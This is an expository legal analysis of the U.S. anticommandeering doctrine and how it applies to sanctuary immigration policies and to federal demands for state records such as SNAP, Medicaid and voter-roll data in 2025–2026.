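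The government replied that the sheriffs were not making policy and that the burden was small and temporary. Scalia answered that deciding how much police time a background check deserves is a policy decision. Even if it were not, he did not see how reducing state officers to carrying out someone else's instructions would make states more independent. He also refused to weigh the law's benefits against its burdens, because its whole purpose was to direct state officers. The ruling protects city and county officials too.

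Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, thought the rule could leave the country helpless in an epidemic or a terrorist attack, when local staff might be the only ones available. He also warned that it would push the federal government to build "vast national bureaucracies." For gun checks, the sheriffs' replacement was largely a database. The FBI's instant-check system opened on schedule, seventeen months after the decision. The federal program then no longer depended on the sheriffs, so their victory had only briefly deprived the government of a convenience.

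### Sports betting

In 1992 Congress made it unlawful for a state to "authorize by law" betting on sports, though it did not make such betting a federal crime. New Jersey legalized it anyway in 2012 and lost in court. The appeals court had suggested that the state was free to repeal its old prohibitions, so in 2014 the legislature repealed them for adults betting at racetracks and Atlantic City casinos, but the state lost again. The lower courts reasoned that the federal law did not commandeer anyone, because it prohibited some state actions but did not require any.

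The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). It first held that repealing a ban on betting authorizes betting, so the federal law in effect required New Jersey to keep its ban. It then held, 7–2, that this requirement violated the anticommandeering rule (Center for the Study of Federalism, *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association (2018)*, 2019). Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that there is no meaningful difference between ordering a state to pass a law and forbidding it to pass one, because Congress dictates the content of state law in both cases. That reasoning matters for data because a federal lawyer can easily rewrite "share your records" as "do not restrict the sharing of your records".

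### What the federal government can still do

Federal officers can enforce federal law in every state without local permission. Congress can also regulate private conduct and displace state laws that conflict with its rules. It could have directly banned sports betting by individuals and casinos, and New Jersey would have had no defence under the anticommandeering rule. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), Congress can let states keep regulating an activity only if they follow federal standards. Under *Murphy*, however, a federal law can preempt state law only if it regulates private actors.

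Laws that apply to states and private parties alike are generally valid too. A state must pay its employees the federal minimum wage, just as private employers must. Congress can also pay states to help. O'Connor noted in her *Printz* concurrence that Congress could contract with willing states to carry out the gun checks, though the Constitution limits how much financial pressure it may apply. State judges must apply federal law, and federal courts can order state officials to obey it, so a state cannot ignore a court order for its records merely by citing the anticommandeering rule.

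Critics reject the whole rule because the Constitution does not contain it. Dorf on Law's *The Political Stakes of Commandeering in Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) calls the rule "made up". The post also distinguishes orders to legislatures from orders to officers, since Congress can nearly always pass a law itself but often has good reasons to leave enforcement to local officials. A post in Reason answers the textual objection by citing the legal scholar Michael Rappaport, who found support for the rule in how people understood the Constitution's words when it was written. The rule looks secure for now, because even Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in *Printz*, agreed in *Murphy* that Congress had broken it.

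### The question that *Printz* left open

The government defended the Brady Act partly by pointing to other federal laws that made states report information. Scalia wrote that laws which "require only the provision of information" did not raise the issue in the case, which was forcing state officers to help run a federal program. Lawyers now speak of an "information-sharing exception" to the rule, but the Court only postponed the question until someone challenged such a law.

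But a state resisting a federal demand for its records today would rely heavily on a footnote in the same opinion. Stevens had argued that Congress could require private people, such as hospital executives, to provide information about gun buyers, so it should be able to require the same of police. Scalia answered that the Brady Act made sheriffs hand over information that "belongs to the State" and search databases that only state officials could use.

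O'Connor approved of leaving the question open for "purely ministerial reporting requirements", meaning routine duties that involve no judgment. Her example was a law requiring police to report missing children to the Justice Department. Stevens thought Congress could impose such duties, and listed others that covered traffic deaths and underground storage tanks. In answer to Scalia's argument about the president's control of law enforcement, he also wrote that laws that "merely involve the gathering of information" raise no separation-of-powers concern. Scholars sometimes cite that line as his view of state data, but his list shows more clearly what he thought about the states' position.

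Three years later the U.S. Supreme Court decided a case about state records, but the law at issue limited disclosure. Some states were selling licensed drivers' names, addresses and other details. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 restricted this, and South Carolina sued. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), all nine justices upheld the act. They accepted that compliance would take state employees time and effort. But the act did not require states to regulate their own citizens or help enforce federal law against private people, and it also covered companies that resold the information. The opinion concluded that the act "regulates the states as the owners of databases," as quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal government can regulate state driver information*.

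Federal lawyers can use that phrase to argue that Congress may regulate a state's database much as it regulates a company's. However, *Reno* concerned an order to keep information private, and obeying it did not require South Carolina to help the federal government investigate anyone. The act also requires states to disclose drivers' information for a few purposes, such as vehicle recalls. The Court mentioned that requirement but did not analyze whether it was commandeering.

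### Section 1373

The closest test so far is 8 U.S.C. 1373, a 1996 federal statute. It bars state and local governments from restricting their officials' exchange of information with federal immigration authorities about anyone's citizenship or immigration status. It does not require officials to collect or send that information. A city can therefore comply by never asking residents about their status, but on its face the statute stops the city from ordering a clerk who knows someone's status to withhold it from those authorities.

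A federal appeals court in New York upheld section 1373 in 1999, largely because it prohibited action rather than requiring it. *Murphy* undercut that reasoning. In a filing in *United States of America v. State of California et al*, California argued that the statute fails under *Murphy* because it dictates what the state's legislature may do and regulates only state actors. Federal trial judges in Philadelphia, Chicago and San Francisco accepted similar arguments in 2018 and held the statute unconstitutional.

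Appeals courts have mostly avoided a ruling that broad. In the California case, the Ninth Circuit decided in 2019 that section 1373 covers only a person's immigration or citizenship status. California could therefore restrict the sharing of release dates and home addresses, which immigration officers often need more. The Third Circuit held in 2021 that section 1373 could not preempt New Jersey's limits on police cooperation, because it regulates governments, not private people. The Second Circuit was more sympathetic to the federal government. In 2020 it let the Justice Department require compliance with section 1373 as a condition of police grants, and it questioned whether states have any reserved power to keep immigration information from federal officials. The sanctuary lawsuits of 2025 and 2026 have raised section 1373 again.

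These rulings give states considerable room to restrict what their employees share. They offer less guidance on a direct federal order to hand over a database, because section 1373 contains no such order.

### The argument for protecting data

*Data Federalism* (Fahey 2022) makes the fullest case that the rule should cover information, as part of a wider account of data as a form of government power. Some of the argument's premises are stronger than others.

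The argument starts with *Printz*, which freed sheriffs from a clerical task and so established that the rule protects more than the power to make laws. A court following *Printz* could not exempt data sharing from the rule just because it is "ministerial", since the government made that argument about the sheriffs' task and lost.

Fahey cites the legal scholar Robert Mikos for the next premise, that gathering and reporting information about people is part of enforcing the law against them. Police work, for example, includes more than making arrests. The argument is strong when a federal order makes state employees search, check or compile something. It is weaker when the order is to copy an existing file, especially if software makes the copy.

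Fahey extends the rule to copying by arguing that data is a state asset. She reasons that if the federal government cannot use a state's employees without consent, it should not be able to take the data they have collected. But the federal government can take a state's land for a national purpose if it pays for it. If courts treated records like land, states might gain a right to compensation but not a right to refuse.

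She is more persuasive when she argues that a state loses control over how its records are used when it shares a copy, even though it keeps the originals. New York issued driver's licenses to undocumented immigrants and promised them confidentiality, and it could not keep that promise if federal agents could demand the records. People who stop believing such promises may stop applying for licenses. Deciding whether to share records, and on what terms, is therefore a policy choice that affects the state's own programs.

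The last premise is historical. Federal and state governments have usually exchanged data through voluntary written agreements, which Fahey treats as evidence that both sides thought consent was necessary. She acknowledges that this practice goes back only decades, while courts usually look for centuries. A 1798 law is also an early counterexample, because it required state courts to send summaries of citizenship applications to the secretary of state. Scalia suggested in *Printz* that such duties may have applied only where a state had chosen to let its courts handle citizenship, and he thought that at most they showed Congress could give orders to judges. Even so, Congress was demanding personal records from state institutions within a decade of the Constitution taking effect.

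In *Data Privacy Federalism 3.0*, Schwartz (2026) accepts Fahey's conclusion and extends it to data that states have already handed over. He argues that federal agencies commandeer a resource when they take records supplied for one program and use them for another without the states' agreement or legislative authority. This claim is harder to fit into the case law, because every anticommandeering case so far has involved an order to a state, and an agency that searches its own copy of the records doesn't order a state to do anything.

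The immigration program Secure Communities shows the effect of this gap. States had long sent arrested people's fingerprints to the FBI. From 2008, the FBI passed them on to the Department of Homeland Security, which checked them against immigration records. The department first presented the program as voluntary. When several states and counties tried to leave, it cancelled the agreements and continued without them, saying that federal agencies didn't need a state's permission to share data with each other. A state could leave only if it stopped sending fingerprints to the FBI, which would have cut its police off from a database they relied on. Fahey argues that courts should treat this choice as coercion under the doctrine that limits federal pressure through grants. No state brought that claim to court.

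### Objections

*Printz* forbids courts to excuse a federal order to state officers because it is easy to obey. The weakest objection to protecting data is therefore that sending a file may place almost no burden on a state. Even an order that is easy to obey can have large effects. For example, a nightly transfer that takes a computer four minutes could put millions of people within reach of a federal search.

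National programs that depend on state reports present a more serious problem. A missing child may cross a state line within hours, and diseases spread between states. If every state could refuse to report, one holdout could leave a gap that paying the other forty-nine would not fill. Congress could offer the holdout money, and most states would probably cooperate without it, but a constitutional rule has to work even when a state refuses.

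Courts could answer this objection by distinguishing what the information is for. A bulk file of names, faces and addresses can be used to find residents to arrest or penalize, while a count of traffic deaths or an alert about a missing child does not serve that purpose. The distinction would be imperfect, because health reports also identify people and an agency can change its purpose later. It would also require judges to examine federal programs closely, which the flat rule in *Printz* does not. But it would protect the records that matter most to central power without endangering routine reporting.

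### Four federal orders

Specific orders make the gaps in the case law easier to see. Suppose Congress issues each order below by statute, directs it only at governments, and offers no money in return.

A federal law requiring city police to run a face search whenever a federal agent asks would closely resemble the Brady Act, because a local officer would have to search a local system for a federal purpose and decide which possible matches to report. The city should win a challenge to such a law, even though a search takes seconds and a city has lower legal status than a state. Existing cases don't settle the question if a private company operates the system, because Congress can regulate companies. A federal order to the company might reach the same images without involving any city employee, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether the rule would protect a city's records held by a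 contractor.

If a federal law required a state motor vehicle agency to upload its photographs every night, the precedents would conflict. The photographs belong to the state, and its employees can use them only because of their jobs, so the *Printz* footnote favours the state. But the law would require the state only to provide information, and *Printz* expressly left open whether Congress can require that. *Reno* also allows Congress to regulate states as owners of databases. Congress could strengthen its position by covering every large holder of identity photographs, public or private. A court would then have to decide whether the law treated them alike, since private companies do not issue driver's licenses. The state has the better argument if the purpose is law enforcement, but a lower court could reasonably rule either way.

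**A state must leave a query interface open to a federal AI agent.** Suppose the state built the interface for its own police, and the federal agent, a program that can plan and run searches by itself, sends it thousands of queries a day. No state employee handles any of them. The federal government would argue that it has conscripted nobody, and that Scalia's worry about the president losing control does not apply because federal officials control the agent. The state could reply that under *Murphy* an order not to close the interface is no different from an order to open one, and that it still has to maintain and secure the system. If that work is trivial, though, the case depends almost entirely on whether the rule protects data as an asset, which the Supreme Court has never held. Of the four orders, this is the one against which the state has the weakest case, because automation has removed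 the officer whose conscription made *Printz* a clear case.

A state has its strongest case when Congress orders it to repeal a ban on voluntarily sharing data with federal agencies. Under *New York*, Congress cannot tell a legislature to enact a law, and under *Murphy*, it cannot dictate whether a legislature keeps or repeals one. Congress might instead declare the ban void and tell state employees that they may share whatever they like. Section 1373 does roughly this for immigration status, but the Third Circuit's reasoning would defeat such a declaration because it regulates only governments. The federal government could try to recast the declaration as giving each employee a personal right to share records. But *Printz* treats control of officers in their official capacity as control of the state, and an employee who opens a state database for a federal agent is acting in that capacity.

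## Sanctuary policies as organized noncooperation

A sanctuary policy is a state or local rule that limits help to federal immigration enforcement. Despite the name, ICE has the same legal power to arrest people in a sanctuary city as anywhere else. These policies govern how local employees use their time, buildings and records. Since 2025, they have been the largest test of the anticommandeering rule.

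### What the policies withhold

Most sanctuary policies concern jails. When ICE learns that local police have arrested someone it wants, it sends the jail a detainer, a request to hold the person for up to 48 hours past the scheduled release so that officers can collect them. Sanctuary jurisdictions decline some or all detainers. Many also refuse to tell ICE when a prisoner will leave or where the prisoner lives. Some forbid police to ask about immigration status, which keeps that information out of local records, and some close the nonpublic parts of public buildings to officers who lack a judge's warrant. Most policies make exceptions, commonly for people convicted of serious crimes.

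The sheriff of Loudoun County, Virginia, handed 330 people to ICE in 2026 before suspending the county's partnership with the agency in November, according to The Post Millennial's *Loudoun County suspends ICE partnership after appeals court upholds state immigration restrictions*. The county jail will now release people on their scheduled date even if ICE wants custody of them. New York City refuses to cooperate on a much larger scale. *NYC Sanctuary Laws Survive* (Fredly, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security counted 14,916 detainers that the city did not honor between January 2025 and mid-September 2026.

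A state also has to make its own counties comply. In November 2026, a judge found that a county in eastern Washington had broken state law by helping federal immigration officers (News From The States' *County violated WA law restricting coordination with ICE, judge rules* (2026)).

### Refusing help and giving orders

States have firm legal grounds for withholding help from federal agents, but usually not for telling them how to behave. That limit comes from the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, which dates to 1819, when the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a federal bank. The doctrine now bars states from regulating the federal government directly and from discriminating against it or its contractors.

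Virginia tried both approaches in the spring of 2026. One law restricted face masks for law enforcement officers, including federal ones, and required them to wear visible identification. The other covered 287(g) agreements, under which ICE deputizes local officers. Schmidt (2026) reported in *Federal Judge Effectively Blocks New State Law Limiting Virginia's Cooperation* that existing agreements had to include a dozen conditions by September 1 or become void. One condition required ICE to disclose agents' names a week before an operation, and another prohibited "mass surveillance technology".

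Judge Robert Payne blocked the mask law in June and most of the partnership law on August 31. He found that the partnership law probably violated the Contracts Clause, which limits a state's power to undo existing contracts, and that it directly regulated federal officers (RedState's *Virginia's Anti-ICE Law Hits a Federal Roadblock* (2026)). Counties that had never signed an agreement still could not do so. In *Trump Loses Two More Sanctuary City Cases*, Somin (2026) called the decision a rare win for the administration and doubted that it would survive an appeal.

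It lasted twelve weeks, until the Fourth Circuit ruled on November 23 that the partnership law could take effect but left the mask law blocked. Judge Toby Heytens wrote that "states may not issue orders directly to the federal government", as quoted in Police1's *Federal appeals court rules against Va. law prohibiting face coverings*. Virginia had argued that its mask law treated all officers alike, but a state may not give federal officers direct orders even if it gives everyone else the same ones. The partnership law gave orders only to Virginia's own local governments. The contract claim failed because the agreements already let the local side leave without cause, according to a Bloomberg Law report quoted in Townhall's *Court Slaps Down Virginia's ICE Mask Ban* (2026).

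Judge Payne had a point about the conditions, since several of them describe what ICE must do. But ICE can reject them and lose only the partnership. Virginia can forbid its counties to work with ICE at all, so offering that work on unattractive terms takes away nothing ICE was entitled to. The ruling is preliminary, and the case now returns to Payne's court.

A state can also restrict how federal agents use its property. In February 2026, Governor Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey barred immigration officers from nonpublic parts of state property unless they have a judicial warrant, and generally prohibited them from using state land as a staging area. Judge Georgette Castner upheld the order in September. She reasoned that New Jersey was acting as a property owner, and that the order would survive even as regulation because it did not substantially interfere with enforcement (Truthout's *Federal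 Judge Upholds New Jersey Order to Bar ICE*). She wrote that a ban on the private detention centres ICE relies on would be different.

New York's limits on civil arrests at courthouses come closer to the legal limit because they restrict federal agents directly. A judge nevertheless dismissed the federal challenge in November 2025. According to Tan and Yoder's summary, *United States v. State of New York* (2025), the judge reasoned that a state has an inherent right to manage its courts and that Congress had shown no intention of displacing an old common-law privilege against such arrests.

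State laws on immigrant detention have had less settled results. New Mexico banned its counties from holding immigrants under contract with ICE. After the Justice Department sued, the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the ban until the case ends, so a county-owned detention centre can keep operating even though the federal government has not won a ruling (KANW's *NM AG Torrez agrees to hold off on enforcing immigrant detention bill* (2026)). In Colorado, a federal judge blocked parts of a law requiring health and safety inspections of immigrant detention centres, according to CBS News' *Federal judge blocks Colorado law requiring health inspections of immigrant detention centers*.

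Conservative states have met the same legal limit when resisting federal gun laws. Missouri's Second Amendment Preservation Act of 2021 declared various federal gun laws invalid within the state and set penalties of $50,000 for police agencies that enforced them. A federal appeals court struck the act down in 2024 because a state cannot nullify federal law, but acknowledged that Missouri could withhold its officers' help. "Gun sanctuaries" that only withhold help rest on the same precedents as New York City's jail rules, including *Printz*, which concerned a federal gun law.

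### Suing federal agents in Illinois

Illinois has the hardest case, over a law it passed in December 2025 that lets people sue anyone who knowingly violates their constitutional rights while carrying out civil immigration enforcement. An 1871 federal statute already allows such suits against state and local officials, but no equivalent statute covers federal officials. The Supreme Court allowed some suits against federal officers in *Bivens*, the 1971 drug-search case that the Illinois law is named after, but has since refused almost every request to extend it.

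Illinois can argue that its law gives federal agents no new instructions, because it makes them liable only for violating the Constitution, which already binds them. An agent who wore a mask in Virginia, by contrast, would have broken a rule that Virginia created. Illinois can also point to the long history of state courts hearing suits against federal officers for trespass and assault.

The federal government can answer that the threat of damages may change how agents work as effectively as a command, especially when they must make quick decisions that a jury will judge later. It can also answer that the Illinois law singles out the federal government, because the law covers only civil immigration enforcement, which is almost entirely federal work. In 2022 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington State law because it singled out the federal government for extra costs. That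 law made workers' compensation easier to obtain only for people employed on a federal nuclear site.

Judge Castner rejected a discrimination claim in New Jersey because no other government enforces civil immigration law, so New Jersey had not treated anyone else better. That reasoning helps Illinois less because New Jersey was deciding who could use its buildings, while Illinois imposes liability for what federal agents do anywhere in the state. Illinois could largely remove the discrimination problem by letting people sue any officer, state or federal, for a constitutional violation in any kind of police work. A court would then have to decide whether a state remedy for breaking a federal rule counts as regulating the federal government.

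Bilyk (2026) reported in *Judge: Feds can challenge IL laws teeing up lawsuits vs ICE agents* that the federal suit against the Illinois law survived a motion to dismiss in August 2026. The decision lets the challenge proceed but does not settle who is right.

### The suits over custody and information

President Trump signed an executive order against sanctuary jurisdictions in April 2025, and the Justice Department sued many of them. The department has mostly lost in the trial courts. A judge dismissed the Illinois case in July 2025, and other judges ruled against the administration in cases involving Colorado and Denver, four New Jersey cities, Minnesota, Boston, and Rochester, New York. In the Colorado case, Judge Gordon Gallagher called local help with deportation "voluntary" (Denverite). The Rochester judge found that the city's rules governed only city employees.

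The Illinois judge treated control of information as part of the right to refuse. She wrote that a city cannot "affirmatively opt out" of enforcing immigration law if it cannot decide what its employees tell ICE (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). She also concluded that section 1373, the federal statute on exchanging information about immigration status, does not cover custody status or release dates.

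Judge Ramon Reyes gave a fuller version of the argument when he dismissed the New York City case on October 15, 2026. He held that federal law does not require the city to share release dates, whereabouts or other custody information, according to KSL's *US judge tosses Trump administration lawsuit over New York City 'sanctuary' laws*. The federal government also could not challenge the city's rule against holding people on detainers, because New York State law already forbids such detention and would still forbid it if the city lost.

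Reyes added that the government would have lost anyway under the Tenth Amendment. Federal lawyers said they wanted only to remove obstacles, not to compel anyone's help. *Trump Loses Another Sanctuary City Case* (Somin 2026) quotes Reyes's reply that without its rules, the city could no longer stop its employees from spending public resources on detention and information-sharing. He reasoned that barring a city from telling its own staff not to help is much the same as ordering the city to help, and *Murphy*, the sports-betting case, supports him.

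The Second Circuit, which hears appeals from New York, has not yet upheld this reasoning. It was the court that was more sympathetic to the federal government in 2020. The government appealed the Rochester ruling on October 30, so the Second Circuit may revisit the question.

### The duty that Congress assigned

The Justice Department argues in its complaint in *United States v. New Mexico* (2026) that laws restricting jails' cooperation with ICE thwart the president's constitutional obligation to see that immigration law is enforced. Under that law, federal officers "shall take into custody" certain noncitizens with criminal records when they leave jail. Officers can do this easily if the jail tells them the release time and lets them in. If it does neither, they have to search for someone who now knows that ICE is looking.

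The safety argument has substance because guards have already searched a person who is arrested inside a jail, while an arrest on a street exposes officers and bystanders to more risk. In its suit against New York City, the Justice Department cited the July 2025 shooting of an off-duty border officer and alleged that the city had earlier released one of the attackers despite a detainer. Homeland Security says that the people named in the city's 14,916 unhonored detainers had a combined 47,750 criminal charges and convictions, though it does not separate the two in that total.

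Some appeals judges take the federal position seriously. At a hearing on October 29, the Seventh Circuit asked the administration how declining to hand over prisoners amounts to unlawful interference, but it was skeptical that handing them over would amount to commandeering (Bott, 2026, *7th Circ. Probes Trump's Challenge Of Ill. Sanctuary Laws*). Letting an officer collect a prisoner at the jail takes little work. In the Colorado appeal before the Tenth Circuit, the state argues that the administration wants to compel help that Congress made voluntary (Lotshaw, 2026). Neither court appears to have ruled by early December.

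The states currently have the better legal argument, because Congress gave the duty of arrest to federal officers and *Printz* protects local officers even from light duties. But even if the federal government's legal theory fails, it can still be right about the consequences, because sanctuary policies make a lawful federal task harder, and their supporters usually intend them to.

### How much harder

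The best-known measurement is in legal scholar David Hausman's 2020 paper, *Sanctuary policies reduce deportations without increasing crime*. It compares deportations and crime before and after counties adopted sanctuary policies between 2010 and 2015, with other counties as a baseline. The policies cut deportations by about a third. Deportations of people without criminal convictions fell by about half, while deportations of people with violent convictions did not fall detectably. The policies had no detectable effect on crime.

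The finding about violent convictions has at least two explanations. ICE may have sent its own officers after the people it most wanted, or the counties may have kept helping in serious cases. Either way, refusal mainly protected people ICE would not have spent much effort to find. The study covers a period when ICE had fewer officers and the Obama administration was narrowing its deportation priorities, so its estimate may not apply today.

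More recent arrest records suggest that when state and local governments refuse to cooperate, ICE makes many arrests in the community instead of in jails. CNN's analysis of ICE data from the first half of 2025 found that most arrests in Republican-voting states took place in jails and prisons, while most in Democratic-voting states took place in the community. These states differ in other ways too, so the comparison cannot show how many arrests sanctuary policies prevented.

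AI weakens some forms of noncooperation more than others. ICE's lead-finding software can often supply an address that a city refuses to share, and a face-scanning app can confirm who opened the door. Neither tool can hold a person until an officer arrives, as a jail does when it honors a detainer.

### Chicago and Minneapolis

In the fall of 2025 the administration answered Chicago's refusal by sending its own agents, in an operation it called Midway Blitz. Illinois already barred most local help with immigration enforcement. Homeland Security still reported more than 3,000 arrests, so the refusal did not prevent large-scale enforcement.

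The Minneapolis operation, which began in December 2025, was bigger. At its height, about 3,000 federal agents were in the area, several times the size of the city's police force. When it ended in February 2026, after more than two months, the department reported more than 4,000 arrests, fewer than two for each agent present at the peak. Loudoun County's jail handed over 330 people in under a year, and ICE only had to pick them up. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because many agents in Minneapolis were there for only part of the operation, and some were controlling crowds or investigating fraud.

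Tom Homan, the White House official who took over the operation in late January, gave a more direct indication of how many extra officers noncooperation requires. On February 4 he announced that 700 officers would leave Minnesota and credited new cooperation from county jails, which meant that fewer officers had to make arrests on the street. Taken at face value, his explanation implies that the lack of cooperation had required about 700 extra officers in one state. The true figure may be lower, because the administration had a separate reason to reduce their numbers after agents shot and killed two American citizens in Minneapolis in January.

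Courts did little to limit the agents' authority. A federal judge declined in January to halt the Minneapolis operation, although Minnesota argued that the administration was using it to force the state to change its policies. In Chicago, protesters and journalists won an order restricting agents' use of force, but the Seventh Circuit lifted it in March 2026, calling it "overbroad" and "constitutionally suspect" (Fox News' *Appeals court lifts injunction on Trump’s Chicago immigration operation*). Illinois's own suit over federal immigration enforcement was dismissed, at least for now, Bilyk (2026) reported in December in *Illinois Dems’ ICE-freezing lawsuit tossed, for now*.

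Refusal thus means that the federal government needs more officers and time, and Congress can fund both. In July 2025 Congress gave ICE about $75 billion to spend over several years, and by January 2026 Homeland Security said that the agency had more than doubled its force to 22,000 officers and agents. That force is still too small to cover all of the country's more than 3,000 counties at once. If the 3,000 agents in Minneapolis had all come from ICE, they would have been about one in seven of its officers and agents.

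## Federal demands for state-held records

Since 2025, federal agencies have demanded personal data on food assistance recipients and voters from nearly every state, and have passed Medicaid records to immigration officers. The government can copy a state's records for almost nothing and search them in every later case, whereas it has to pay a great deal to send thousands of agents into each city.

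### Power that can be copied

Fahey explains in *Data Federalism* that data is nonrival, meaning one government can use it without leaving less for another. By contrast, a state that lends a police officer to a federal task force has one fewer on patrol. Data also becomes more valuable when combined with other data about the same person. An address is more useful to an investigator who also knows where the person works and whether they are a citizen.

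Both properties encourage governments to pool their data. The National Crime Information Center combines federal, state and local records of arrests and fingerprints, and the National Directory of New Hires does the same for wages and employment. Once a state shares records, both governments can act on them, so Fahey calls federalism here "a power multiplier rather than a power divider." The state also has no sure way to get back copies of its records, though it can recall its officers.

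*The Structural Law of Data* (Fahey and Castro Fernandez, 2026) compares data with money, land and troops, which it calls instruments of power. The US Constitution controls public money closely. Officials may spend only what Congress has appropriated, and they must account for it in standard ways. The default for data is permissive. Specialists inside each agency decide what to collect, agencies negotiate transfers with one another, and the government has only begun to measure what data it holds.

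Fahey and Castro Fernandez argue that privacy rights do not fill this gap, because a program can respect every individual's rights and still lack democratic approval. They propose a system of accounts for data, along with technical controls on its movement. The comparison with money probably understates the problem, because Congress can stop an agency's spending by refusing next year's budget, but an agency that already holds a file can keep using it.

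### The order for "unfettered access"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, on March 20, 2025. It directs agencies to give officials chosen by the president or agency heads "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, and to share and consolidate those records. The order also calls for the federal government to have "unfettered access" to data from state programs that receive federal money, according to NPR's *At least 27 states turned over sensitive data about food stamp recipients*.

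The federal government's main stated reason for demanding the records is fraud. CBS News' *DOJ accuses 4 states of refusing to provide SNAP data* reported that the Agriculture Department put improper food assistance payments at $10.1 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, an error rate of 10.6 percent. That total includes honest mistakes as well as fraud. A national file can also reveal problems that no single state can see, such as a household collecting benefits in two states. For voter rolls, the Justice Department cited federal laws that require states to keep accurate lists.

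The order could not by itself bind the states, so each agency had to invoke a statute that entitled it to the records, threaten states into handing them over, or use a copy it already had.

### Food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), once called food stamps, helps about 42 million people a month buy groceries. The federal government funds it and states run it. Federal auditors used to check samples of state records without building a central file. In May 2025 the Agriculture Department told states to turn over names, birth dates, home addresses, Social Security numbers and benefit amounts going back to 2020.

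NPR found that at least 27 states, most with Republican governors, had complied or begun to comply by the autumn of 2025. Nebraska sent 12.5 million lines of data on more than 437,500 people, including their household size, utility costs and child support. But the 27 states had only about 38 percent of SNAP's enrolment, so most of the people whose records the department wanted were in states that held out.

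The department said the first records showed 300,000 possible cases of dead people still enrolled, more than 500,000 "dummy" Social Security numbers, and nearly 4,000 people receiving benefits after being disqualified. Officials in California and Illinois replied that the analysis lacked the detail to draw conclusions, and that many of the findings could have legitimate explanations. A separate system, the National Accuracy Clearinghouse, is meant to catch people who enrol in more than one state, which weakens the case for a central file.

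The U.S. Department of Agriculture threatened to withhold administrative funds from states that refused to hand over their SNAP data. In October 2025 Judge Maxine Chesney of San Francisco barred it from punishing 21 states and Washington, D.C. She found that federal SNAP law probably prohibits the states from disclosing the data, because the law limits the data's use mostly to running the program. The department had claimed a right to pass on any record that indicated a possible violation of law, even to foreign agencies.

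The department demanded the records again in December, with new security rules and the same threat to funding. According to the Associated Press (2026), Kansas also refused but did not join the lawsuit. Chesney ruled for the states a second time in early 2026, holding that the department cannot collect the records without an agreed protocol and that the states had properly rejected one that allowed unrelated uses (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Second Court Order Blocking Trump Administration’s Demands*).

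In the summer of 2026, the Justice Department then sued Kentucky, Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania for the same kind of data. A federal judge in Michigan paused that state's case on October 13 so that the California court could rule first on the "core legal issue" (Law360's *Feds' Mich. SNAP Records Fight Paused Pending Calif. Ruling*). The states that sued and refused to hand over their files have kept them for more than a year, but under preliminary orders.

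### Medicaid

Medicaid is a joint state and federal health insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities. The federal agency that oversees it already held data on enrollees, so the federal government did not have to ask the states for Medicaid records. For decades the government promised applicants that it would not use their information for immigration enforcement, but in 2025 the agency began giving enrollee data to the Department of Homeland Security.

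California and other states sued on July 1, 2025, and the suit eventually included 22 states. In December, Judge Vince Chhabria allowed health officials to give immigration officers six basic fields about people in the country unlawfully, including home address, date of birth and immigration status. He barred them from sharing medical information or the records of citizens, permanent residents and others in the country lawfully. His order set no limits in the other 28 states, according to NPR's *Medicaid can share data with ICE* (2026).

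Health officials soon broke the order. On January 7, 2026, they sent ICE a dataset on millions of people, including some in the country legally. The states did not know exactly what it contained, and in March they asked Chhabria to enforce his order and make the government explain what it had shared (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Asks Court to Enforce Order*). *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (Adlin, 2026) reported that the government agreed at an April 30 hearing to temporarily stop using the 22 states' data for immigration enforcement. Chhabria paused the transfers in late May.

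By then, ICE had given the data to Palantir, the company that built the ELITE targeting tool, according to court filings reported in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026). Health officials also mistakenly sent ICE the same dataset again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE said it deleted the file without using it for enforcement, but a search the next day found that six users still had the January version. An ICE official could not promise that the agency had found "every possible variation of the file", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *ICE was ordered to delete Medicaid data on millions of people*. Palantir said it had purged its copy.

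The dispute remains open. On September 9, Chhabria directed the two sides to agree on the scope of his order because he was unsure how it applied to people who were brought to the country as children and have temporary protection from deportation (Lotshaw (2026), in *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*).

The states could keep their SNAP records while a judge considered the law, but in the Medicaid dispute they had to rely on the federal government to obey limits they could not check. Some families have lost trust in Medicaid regardless of what the judge decides. One mother in a family with legal status told NPR she fears that the insurance keeping her disabled daughter alive could lead to detention or deportation.

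### Voter rolls

States publish or sell limited versions of their voter rolls. The Justice Department wants the full versions, which include driver's license numbers and partial Social Security numbers that make it easier to match voters with other records. Eighteen states cooperated fully. Since September 2025 the department has sued 30 others and Washington, D.C., according to ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump’s DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026). By mid-October 2026 judges had decided 26 of the cases, almost all against the department. Four remained undecided and one state had settled. Republican presidents appointed 12 of the 26 judges, including eight appointed by Trump, so partisanship does not easily explain the results.

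The first seven suits relied mainly on two federal voting laws. Judges found that these laws require states to maintain accurate voter lists but do not let the federal government take them. Later suits relied on Title III of the Civil Rights Act of 1960. Congress passed it because southern officials were destroying or withholding records that would have shown how they kept Black citizens from voting. Title III lets the attorney general demand election records that "come into" an official's possession, provided the attorney general states the basis and purpose of the demand.

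On June 24, 2026, the Sixth Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on the campaign. It held 2–1 that Title III does not cover Michigan's voter file, because state officials created the file rather than receiving it from anyone. The judges compared the officials to a baker, saying that purchased flour and eggs come into the baker's possession but the finished cake does not (Law & Crime's *Appeals court says DOJ wants to seize voter rolls*). The court refused in August to rehear the case, according to Daily Press' *Federal court denies request to rehear dismissal of DOJ lawsuit* (2026).

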